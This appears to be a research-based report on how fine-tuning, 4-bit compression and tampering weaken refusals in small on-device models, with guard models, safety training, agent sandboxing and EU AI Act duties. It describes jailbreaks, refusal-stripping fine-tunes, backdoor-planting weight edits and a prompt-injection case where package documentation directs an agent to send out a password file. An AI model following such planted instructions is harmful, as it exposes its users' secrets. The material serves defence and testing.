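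Aliev and colleagues found that restoring safety after fine-tuning can make a model less accurate. A published method that uses a single safety example nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3 8B but cut its average accuracy on the 12 tasks from 69 to 54 percent. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell from 87 to 19 percent. Qwen2 7B lost less, about 6 points on average. Their own method, HyperSafe, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and attaches a small network that uses the model's internal states to detect harmful requests and trigger a refusal. With HyperSafe, harmful answers fell below 1 percent on every dataset, and accuracy fell by less than a point on average. But someone first has to build the system for each original model, using many fine-tuned copies of it, and Aliev and colleagues did this only for the two larger models.

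### Training on top of 4-bit weights

A company with an older graphics card can compress the model before training it. This method, called QLoRA, stores the frozen weights W in 4 bits and trains A and B at higher precision, so W takes up less than a third of the memory it would uncompressed.

There is little evidence on how fine-tuning affects safety tuning. Le warns that 4-bit QLoRA can substantially weaken safety tuning. Le proposes a repair similar to SafeLoRA and also suggests storing the parts of the model most important to safety at higher precision.

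An adapter trained with QLoRA is fitted to one particular set of rounding errors. Those errors change if the company merges the adapter into the 16-bit weights and then compresses the result for customers. Since the pattern of errors can affect refusals, testing the model at the end of training wouldn't establish how the shipped file behaves.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

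All the methods so far try to protect the model's refusals. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that a model that stops refusing can provide less of it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a single study as evidence that this filtering can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. They warn that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

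Filtering probably suits some dangers better than others. A code assistant does not need detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, and a developer can remove much of that without affecting the assistant's work. But the keystroke recorder reads the keyboard and sends data over a network using the same ordinary functions as games and chat programs. A developer who removed all code containing those functions from the training data would have a poor code assistant.

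Another limit, which Casper and colleagues point out, is that a model with access to web search could find the material its developer left out. A model that knows nothing about a subject might search badly, since human beginners are worse than experts at searching for specialised information, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The problem may be smaller on a phone for now because models such as Gemma 4 E2B still fail most multi-step tasks with software tools, though they are improving quickly.

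Only the model developer can filter the original training data. For a company that downloads the finished weights, the nearest equivalent is unlearning, an attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Casper and colleagues report that some unlearning methods worked well against models equipped with search, but stopped working once someone tampered with the weights.

### Training a model to resist tampering

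People also remove safeguards from open-weight models on purpose and share the altered versions online. Tamper-resistant training aims to stop later fine-tuning from restoring harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute found that current methods can be defeated with a few minutes' work, and newer evidence is mixed.

OpenAI used some protective techniques in its gpt-oss models. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reported that even deliberately fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high-risk capabilities. This result concerns the most dangerous things the models can do, and doesn't show that they still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. The smaller of the two models has about 20 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about models for phones. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain how well these safeguards work against real attacks,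 partly because they are hard to evaluate. Özcan and colleagues want developers to build safeguards into the weights, but call the methods "early-stage and technically demanding".

Part of the difficulty is that each group of researchers has tested its own defence against its own choice of attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It introduces a common set of tests and uses it to evaluate 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

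Li and colleagues tested two protective methods, Vaccine and RepNoise, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, against an attack that edits the weights to plant a hidden trigger. On Llama 3.2 3B, Vaccine cut the attack's success at a news-sorting task from 40 to 10 percent. But it also cut the share of ordinary stories the model sorted correctly from 32 to 13 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four categories. RepNoise did not reduce the attack's success on that task, and it lowered the model's accuracy by 5 points. Qwen3 4B lost no accuracy under either method, and Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models can better withstand this kind of training.

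## Tests and safeguards a product maker can apply on the device

The six-person company can't predict from the original model's test results what its 4-bit file will refuse, and it has no server from which to monitor the file in use. It can still test the file, add a filter, give the model more safety training, limit what the model can access, and send out updates. Each measure does part of what a hosting provider does centrally.

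| Measure | What it partly replaces | Cost to the customer | How a customer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the shipped file | Watching real requests and fixing failures as they appear | None | Alter or swap the file, so the results no longer apply |
| Guard model | Input and output filters | Tens to hundreds of megabytes; often 25 to 150 milliseconds per request; no data leaves the device | Switch it off, or run the main model in another program |
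| Extra safety training | The provider's ability to retrain its hosted model | No memory; longer replies to some suspicious requests | Fine-tune it away |
| Limits on tasks and tools | The provider's control over what its model can reach | Some interruptions; the model reads fewer private files | Change the settings or the extension's code |
| Updates | Patches and withdrawals | A download; the company learns that the customer uses the product | Decline them, or stay offline |
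| Incident reports | The central log | Whatever text the customer agrees to send | Never send one |

### Testing the file that ships

The company should run the finished file and the original 16-bit model on the same prompts, with the program, settings and standing instructions that customers will get. If the finished file refuses less often, a third run, on the fine-tuned model before compression, will show which step caused the drop.

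The test needs two sets of prompts. One contains harmful requests, both plainly stated and worded as jailbreaks, including many that a code assistant might receive. The other contains harmless requests that look similar, such as how to find a keylogger on one's own laptop. Without the second set, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the original refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and the company wants to notice if its own version refuses only 80 percent. The number of prompts it needs for each version is roughly:

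n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80 percent power). The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The company therefore needs about 200 prompts per version. With only 50, it would miss the same fall about 70 percent of the time. Smaller falls take many more prompts to detect, about 680 per version for a drop from 90 to 85 percent.

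That formula assumes the two versions answered different prompts. Since both answer the same ones, the company can compare them prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, and count only the prompts where one version refuses and the other complies. If 12 percent of prompts go from refusal to compliance and 2 percent go the other way, the company needs only about 110 prompts. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

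Comparing results prompt by prompt also reveals changes that cancel out in the average, as they did in Kaya's 8-bit files. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied compressed models that judge other models' answers, and in its main experiments nearly all the reversals came in close decisions. If refusals behave similarly, a test made up of outrageous requests, which the model refuses by a wide margin, will miss most of the effect of compression.

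Product makers have little official guidance on these tests and safeguards. Consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover refusal testing.

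### Several answers to each prompt

Unless the temperature is zero, the program picks each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and give instructions the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each prompt, five at each of four temperatures. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the answers did not all fall into the same category (refusal, partial help or full help).

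Suppose the model, when asked for a keystroke recorder, writes it one time in ten and refuses the other nine. A test that samples one answer will record a refusal 90 percent of the time. A customer who generates ten answers by pressing "try again" has a 65 percent chance of getting the program at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The number of answers to collect per prompt depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at 1.0. Larsen recommends one answer at zero, three at low temperatures and more above that. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed. Most of the unstable prompts for this model asked for copyrighted text. Among hacking requests, the category closest to the keystroke recorder, 22 percent were unstable.

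Average results vary less from run to run than results for single prompts. When Xu and colleagues repeated their cache experiments with random sampling, the share of lost refusals changed by less than 5 percentage points. One answer per prompt may therefore be enough to compare two versions overall, but it is a poor way to find requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

Five answers to each of 200 prompts are not 1,000 independent tests, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so collecting more answers doesn't replace testing more prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that handles repeated answers and paired comparisons.

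A company with one spare laptop mainly needs time to run the tests. Testing two versions on 200 harmful prompts, with five answers to each prompt, produces 2,000 answers and takes just under three hours at five seconds per answer. Somebody should then read a sample, since automated judges make mistakes.

### How LiteLMGuard filters a prompt

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks prompts or replies for harmful content. Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, built one for phones. It works in three steps:

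1. The chat app passes the user's prompt to ELECTRA, a text classifier with 15 million parameters, stored on the phone.
2. The classifier labels the prompt "answerable" or "not answerable".
3. If the prompt is not answerable, the app shows a refusal and the main model never receives it. Otherwise the main model replies as usual, and nothing checks the reply.

To train the classifier, Nakka and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 2,440 prompts across 61 categories of harm, including prompts it could answer and prompts it could not in each category. The classifier therefore learned from GPT-4o's predictions of what it would refuse. It doesn't depend on the main model's weights, so it still works if fine-tuning or compression has stopped that model from refusing harmful prompts.

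A test of the guard used seven small models and 170 harmful requests, asked directly and through two jailbreaks, DeepInception and AutoDAN. Phi-2 gave unsafe answers to about 85 percent of the direct requests without the guard, and to between 3 and 12 percent with it. The guard stopped every DeepInception prompt. It did worst against AutoDAN, where up to 18 percent of prompts still got unsafe answers.

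In tests by Nakka and colleagues, LiteLMGuard blocked about 94 percent of harmful prompts and reduced each model's unsafe answers by an average of 87 percent. They describe the second figure as defending against "over 87 percent" of harmful prompts, although it measures the reduction in unsafe answers. It is lower than the first because some models gave very few unsafe answers without the guard, so a single miss greatly lowered their percentage reduction. They call the 94 percent "filtering accuracy", but the test contained no harmless prompts and so couldn't detect false alarms. On a separate test with both harmful and harmless prompts, the error rates for false alarms and missed harmful prompts were 1.6 and 2.9 percent, but it is unclear which was which.

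The guard's check took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones, though some prompts on a Pixel 8 took nearly half a second. Nobody would notice a 135-millisecond delay in a chat window, but it would make a code completion extension feel slow, because the editor may call the model at every pause in typing. The company could run the guard only on written requests, which are also the kind of text it was trained on.

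### Other small guards

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small guards to copy the verdicts of the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B. They tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, and timed them on an ordinary desktop processor.

| Guard | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Typical delay |
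|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| Based on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |

The small guards did about as well as the large one, but all three let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. These results aren't directly comparable with LiteLMGuard's 94 percent because the tests differ. In Nakka and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 caught at least 96 percent of the direct requests. LiteLMGuard would probably also block fewer prompts in the harder test.

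Compression affects guards too. The 128-millisecond figure is for an 8-bit version of the Qwen guard, while the blocking rates are for the uncompressed version. The 8-bit version scored lower at identifying the type of harm, so the company should test the guard file it ships as well as the main model.

At 8 bits, the Qwen guard takes up about half a gigabyte. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) sets memory limits for test scenarios on phones, with 300 megabytes for checking the tone of a message and 512 for spotting spam. A guard of that size would use up either allowance. LiteLMGuard's classifier needs about 60 megabytes even at 32 bits per weight. *GLiGuard* (2026), which is between the two in size at 0.3 billion parameters, came within 1.7 points of the best guard in its comparison at detecting harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a guard with 0.8 billion parameters for every request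 and another for doubtful cases with 4 billion, which is larger than the model the extension is built on.

A guard that reads only prompts can't catch harm that first appears in the reply, such as a security hole in login code written for an innocent request. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) adds checks on both the prompts and the replies of Qwen3 4B. Together with the model's own refusals, these checks blocked 88 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 69 percent for the model alone. They also raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 1.5 to 10.5 percent. On another set of 400 harmful requests, removing the input check raised the attack success rate from 0.25 to 6.75 percent, while removing the output check didn't change it. Output checks seem more useful against errors than against openly harmful requests. They also make the customer wait, because the check can't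 finish until the whole reply has been generated.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Most programmers never ask for malware. Assume that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that customers make 100,000 requests. With the published rates for the Qwen guard, the result is:

| Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 71 | 29 |
| 99,900 harmless | 3,796 | 96,104 |

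Only 71 of the 3,867 blocked requests are harmful, or about 1 in 54. Yet da Cruz Filho and colleagues report that 99.4 percent of the prompts this guard blocked were harmful. Both figures are correct because their test had nearly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, while harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in the extension. For half of its blocks there to be right, the guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.07 percent.

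The real rate in a code editor is probably below 3.8 percent, because the researchers deliberately chose many harmless prompts that look harmful. If it were ten times lower, about 1 block in 6 would be right. But at the published rate, someone who makes 100 requests a day would get about four wrongful refusals daily, and would soon look for the off switch. (Nakka and colleagues' own test app had one, so that they could compare results with and without the guard.)

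The company can raise the score at which the guard blocks a request, but this lets through a larger number of harmful requests. It can also use a milder response than refusal. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that detects requests suggesting a risk of self-harm and passes information about the risk to the main model so that it can adjust its answer. The company should not treat a single blocked request as evidence against a customer.

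### EASE and safety training for small models

Safety training takes up no extra memory and is harder to remove than a guard. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues designed a form of it for small models, starting from a trade-off between safety and speed. Models that learn only to refuse are easy to trick with a disguised request. Teaching them to reason about safety first makes them harder to trick, but they then reason about every request, which is slow on a phone.

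In the first phase of EASE, a larger model receives 10,000 jailbreak requests with the relevant safety rules and writes out its reasoning and answer for each. A safety classifier discards harmful answers, and the small model trains on the rest without seeing the rules. In the second phase, Shi and colleagues look for jailbreaks that succeed against the original small model. They train the new version to reason about 1,500 of these, but to respond directly to ordinary tasks and plainly harmful requests.

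The best teacher was a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. Much larger models were less effective teachers, perhaps because a small model can't follow their reasoning. A model with 7 billion parameters sometimes gave harmful answers itself.

The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The last column is the average length of Llama 3.2 3B's replies to simple common-sense questions.

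| Extra training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Reply length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% | 27 |
| Refusals only | 23.3% | 18.5% | 12.7% | 29 |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 340 |
| EASE | 6.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 33 |

Llama 3.2 3B lost about 1 point on a general knowledge test and less than half a point on school maths. These are good results for models of this size, but the WildJailbreak figures may overstate EASE's benefit, since its second training phase used examples from the same collection. The classifier that filtered the training data also judged the final answers. The improvement was still large against jailbreaks from other sources. On malicious requests taken from real conversations, Llama 3.2 3B's rate fell from 40 to 8 percent.

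Shi and colleagues don't report whether the trained models refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to check. With a stronger safety prompt during training, Qwen3 0.6B failed on an average of 5 percent of one set of harmful requests instead of 73 percent. It also wrongly refused about 24 percent of one set of harmless requests instead of almost none, though this rate varied widely between runs.

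EASE also has no published results after compression. The company would probably do best to apply EASE after the LoRA training, which might otherwise undo it, and then compress the model and test the final file.

### Narrower tasks, fewer tools and confirmation

All the measures so far are meant to make the model's text safer. The company can also limit the effects of bad text, which doesn't require a better model.

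A product maker can start by limiting what the product does. A coding extension that only completes code, a few lines at a time and with no chat window, is a clumsy tool for writing a whole malicious program, although a user could still describe the program in a comment and accept it piece by piece. Products with simpler jobs can restrict the model's output more tightly. A calendar app that accepts only a date, a time and a title from the model has no way to display instructions for a crime.

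Deciding whether a request is on topic can be difficult. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B to sort banking questions into 77 types, it got 28 percent right using written definitions alone and 83 percent right when it also saw similar examples. Choosing only between on-topic and off-topic should be easier, but the company would have to measure its own filter's error rate.

The risk is greater if the extension can act. Suppose the company adds an agent that reads files and runs commands, and a customer asks it to fix a failing test. The agent opens the documentation of a package the customer downloaded, where someone has hidden a sentence telling AI assistants to copy the user's password file to a web address. This trick is called prompt injection, and small models can fall for it. A guard on the customer's prompts would find nothing wrong, because the customer's request was innocent.

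The company can limit the damage by writing rules into the extension's ordinary code, where the model can't argue with them:

- The agent can open files only in the current project, and never files that hold passwords or keys.
- It can run the project's tests and the code formatter, but no other commands without permission.
- It has no access to the network.
- It must ask before it deletes files, installs a package or publishes code, and the extension shows the exact command, not the model's description of it.

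In the example, the extension refuses to open the password file because it is outside the project. Even if the file were inside, the agent would have no connection to send it over. Telling the model not to read passwords would be a much weaker safeguard, because the hidden sentence is also an instruction and the model might follow it instead.

The company should ask for confirmation only for the few actions that are hard to reverse, because people stop reading dialog boxes that appear every minute. Apart from these confirmations, limits on what the model can access add almost no delay, and they improve privacy because the model can read less of the customer's disk. The customer can loosen the limits, but they mainly protect the customer's own files.

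Phone agents that operate other apps are harder to confine with a list of files and commands. *MobileGrail* (2026) presents a small guard model for these agents that receives a screenshot and the agent's last three steps. The guard ran on a phone chip with weights at 8 or 4 bits, so screenshots of private messages need not leave the device.

### Updates, a record of components, and reports

If customers find a wording that gets past the guard, the company can publish a fix through the editor's marketplace. The fix need not include a new model, which would mean a download of nearly 2 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues keep their filtering rules and thresholds in a separate configuration file, so a product maker can change them without retraining anything. A company using that design could send out a new rule in a few kilobytes. It should repeat the refusal test before any update that touches the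 model, the program that runs it or the settings. Some customers will stay on old versions, so the company should also announce how long it will support each one. (European Union law makes some security updates a duty.)

To know which customers need a fix, the company has to know what it shipped. For each release, it should record:

- the original model's exact version and checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file;
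- the LoRA training data and settings;
- the compression tool, its version and the format;
- the program that runs the model, with its cache setting, temperature and standing instructions;
- the guard model and its threshold;
- the test results for that combination.

Recording the compression tool and model checksum for each release costs customers nothing, and it lets the company find the affected releases in minutes if a bug turns up in the tool. Each time the extension starts, it can also compare the model file with the recorded checksum. This would reveal that malware had swapped the file, unless the malware could also rewrite the extension and remove the check.

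The provider's log is the hardest thing to replace. Zhou and colleagues' system records every safety decision, including decisions to allow a request, with the rule that applied and the evidence for it. Such a log would help the company explain a failure. But their example entries contain the full prompt, and a programmer's prompts may include a client's code. The extension could keep the log on the laptop, delete entries after a few days and send nothing by default.

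A "report a problem" button could then let the customer choose one log entry, review its contents, remove anything private and send it with the release number. The company would learn about bad suggestions and wrongful refusals this way, but it couldn't calculate how common they are without knowing how many requests people make. The victim of a keystroke recorder isn't a customer and can't use the button, so the company also needs a public address where outsiders can report harm.

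## European Union duties for releasing or modifying a small model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and for the products people build with them. The rules for models apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Someone can be a provider without hosting the model. The provider of a small open-weight model is usually its developer, whose duties mostly concern documentation and copyright.

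Uploading weights to a repository for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, even if the developer is based elsewhere and charges nothing. The developer, not the repository, is then the provider. The AI Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so someone who shares a model as a hobby may have no duties under these rules.

### When a small model counts as general-purpose

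The duties apply only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a numerical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, including code, or make images or video from text.

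The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its example models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

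The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, while an unusually versatile model could qualify below 10²³. A developer might therefore argue that a model that only completes code is too narrow to count, though the Commission gives no such example. The argument would be harder to make for a coding model that also answers questions in ordinary English.

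The figure was still 10²³ in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026) by Mayer Brown, another law firm. The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, though Mayer Brown dates them to 2026, which could suggest a new version. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

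### Training compute of real small models

A developer can estimate the number of training operations, C, from the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission applies this formula to several real models, which it doesn't name. For one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

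6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.75 × 10²³

That model falls below the threshold, but four smaller ones in the same annex exceed it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.75 × 10²³ | No |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
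| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |

The largest model in the table is the only one below the threshold, because its developer trained it on much less text. A model with 3 billion parameters passes the threshold when trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters when trained on about 17 trillion.

Developers can also estimate the number of operations used in training from their hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the running time, the processors' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ operations for a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 processor-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. This is the highest figure in the annex, although the model is one of the smallest there.

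The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For some models, how the developer counts parameters could still determine whether the model crosses the threshold. Gemma 4 E2B would cross it at about 3.3 trillion tokens if Google counted all 5.1 billion parameters, but at about 7.2 trillion if it counted only the 2.3 billion "effective" ones. The formula uses total parameters, but the effective count probably gives a better estimate for E2B because its lookup tables need very little arithmetic.

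### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties. An open-source release that meets certain conditions is exempt from two of them.

| Duty | Ordinary release | Qualifying open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities to request | Required | Exempt |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems | Required | Exempt |
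| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Required | Required |

Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Qualifying open-source releases are exempt from this too, so a product maker using an Apache-licensed model from China or the United States may have nobody in Europe to contact about it.

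The reasoning behind the exemption is that publishing a model's weights and instructions already makes it fairly transparent. Publishing them reveals little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects remain.

The exemption affects what information the six-person company can demand. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider without the exemption must tell product makers about the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy and training data, and how to integrate it. If the model is exempt, the company has to rely on what the developer makes public, which must include the model's capabilities and limitations, the inputs and outputs it handles, and the technical means of building it into a product.

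None of the four duties requires a model to refuse anything. The first requires the developer to document the results of its own tests, but the developer has to show them only to the authorities, and only if they ask. Exempt developers don't have to keep this documentation.

### Licences and other conditions for the exemption

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence is ruled out if, for example, it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT have none of these restrictions. The Llama 3.2 licence fails because of its 700-million-user limit, even though hardly any firm has that many users.

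Licence terms that ban harmful uses are harder to classify. The Commission first says that a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from terms on attribution and on sharing the model under similar conditions. But it later allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular groups.

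A ban on developing weapons would probably pass that test. The ban on sexually explicit content in Google's older Gemma policy would be harder to defend, since much of that content is legal and endangers nobody. Responsible-AI licences contain both kinds of restriction, so a developer using one can't be sure of qualifying for the exemption. Google avoided this uncertainty for Gemma 4 by releasing it under the Apache licence.

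The Commission is more permissive on this point than the Open Source Initiative, so the revised Apache licence that Chae and colleagues proposed could qualify for the EU exemption if the developer wrote the attached use policy narrowly enough.

To keep the exemption, the developer also can't make money from access to the model. Charging businesses while giving academics free access would lose the exemption, and so would offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. The developer may still sell optional support. The Commission treats collecting personal data as payment unless the developer uses the data only for security. A developer may verify users before a download, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But if it asks for email addresses and then uses them for marketing, it could lose the exemption.

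### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act imposes safety duties only on providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that match the most advanced ones and could do harm on a large scale. These providers must test their models against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An open-source licence does not exempt them from these duties.

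The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 4 billion parameters would need about 420 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, and the highest count in the Commission's annex is 36 trillion. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, but this is very unlikely for a model that runs on a phone.

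Counting training operations can understate what a small model can do. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, and the Commission doesn't make them count the operations used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore become considerably more capable while its official total hardly changed.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick points out that this rule applies only to people outside the original developer. When a developer fine-tunes or compresses its own model, the Commission treats the result as the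 same model, and the developer must keep the existing documents up to date.

A modifier above the threshold takes on the Article 53 duties, but only for the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU also needs a representative. Any modifier that releases the result under a qualifying open-source licence should get the same exemptions as other providers.

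The six-person company is nowhere near the threshold. Suppose it has 20,000 examples of code, each about 500 tokens long, and trains on them three times. That makes 30 million tokens. For its model with 3 billion parameters, the estimate is:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 5.4 × 10¹⁷

This is slightly too high, because LoRA skips some of the arithmetic. If the developer originally trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, the threshold is:

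⅓ × 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²²

The company's training falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 130,000. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the amount of text matters. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train on 4 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used. At the speed the Commission assumes for an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor, a single processor would finish the company's LoRA training in about an hour but need about 15 years to reach the threshold.

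If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The company would still be about 60,000 times below that. Ordinary quantization involves no training.

The company could also become the provider of the whole model without training anything. This happens if a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but the company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. The company would then have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen, so it should check for such an exclusion before choosing a model.

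### Lost refusals below the threshold

The amount of training is a poor measure of how much a model's refusals have changed. Springer and colleagues made Qwen3 1.7B much more harmful by training it on a hundred school maths problems. If those problems averaged 300 tokens and the model saw each one three times, the training took about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly six seconds on the A100. Even the Commission's fallback threshold is more than 30 million times higher. A modifier could therefore release that model in the EU without taking on any of the Act's duties for models.

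The one-third figure is only a guide, so a regulator could argue that a model that has lost its refusals has changed significantly, however little training it took. But the Commission's criteria are generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and losing refusals usually adds nothing to a model's knowledge. Even if the argument succeeded, the modifier would have to document the change and the new data, but wouldn't have to restore the refusals.

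The European Commission says it set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". In the guidelines, it adds that it expects a modification this large to produce a noticeably different model and to involve enough new data to matter for copyright. It set the threshold as a fraction instead of a fixed number of operations because training on the same text takes more operations for a large model than for a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so later. It may revise its approach.

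These are reasonable grounds for deciding who should document training data, but they have little to do with refusals. Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy way to protect refusals. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on the hundred maths problems would cover nearly all fine-tuned models, including those that had become safer, and commercial modifiers would have to write copyright policies for them. Requiring modifiers to measure refusals before passing on a modified model would address the problem more directly, but the Act's rules for models do not require this.

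### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Commission's AI Office would start enforcing them on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand information, test models and order a provider to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for models.

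Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, so if its small versions count as general-purpose, Google has had to provide the copyright policy and training summary for them since release. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before August 2025. This deadline should apply to Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, both released in 2024. Their developers don't have to retrain old models or reconstruct lost records of training data where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

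The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and to have prepared the documents. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

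The Office is unlikely to prioritize small models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside complaints may therefore matter more. The Office has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and the six-person company could use it to report a developer that never published its training summary.

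The Commission's strongest power is to recall a model. On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Such an order could end access to a hosted model within hours, but for a small open-weight model it would only stop new downloads from the official page.

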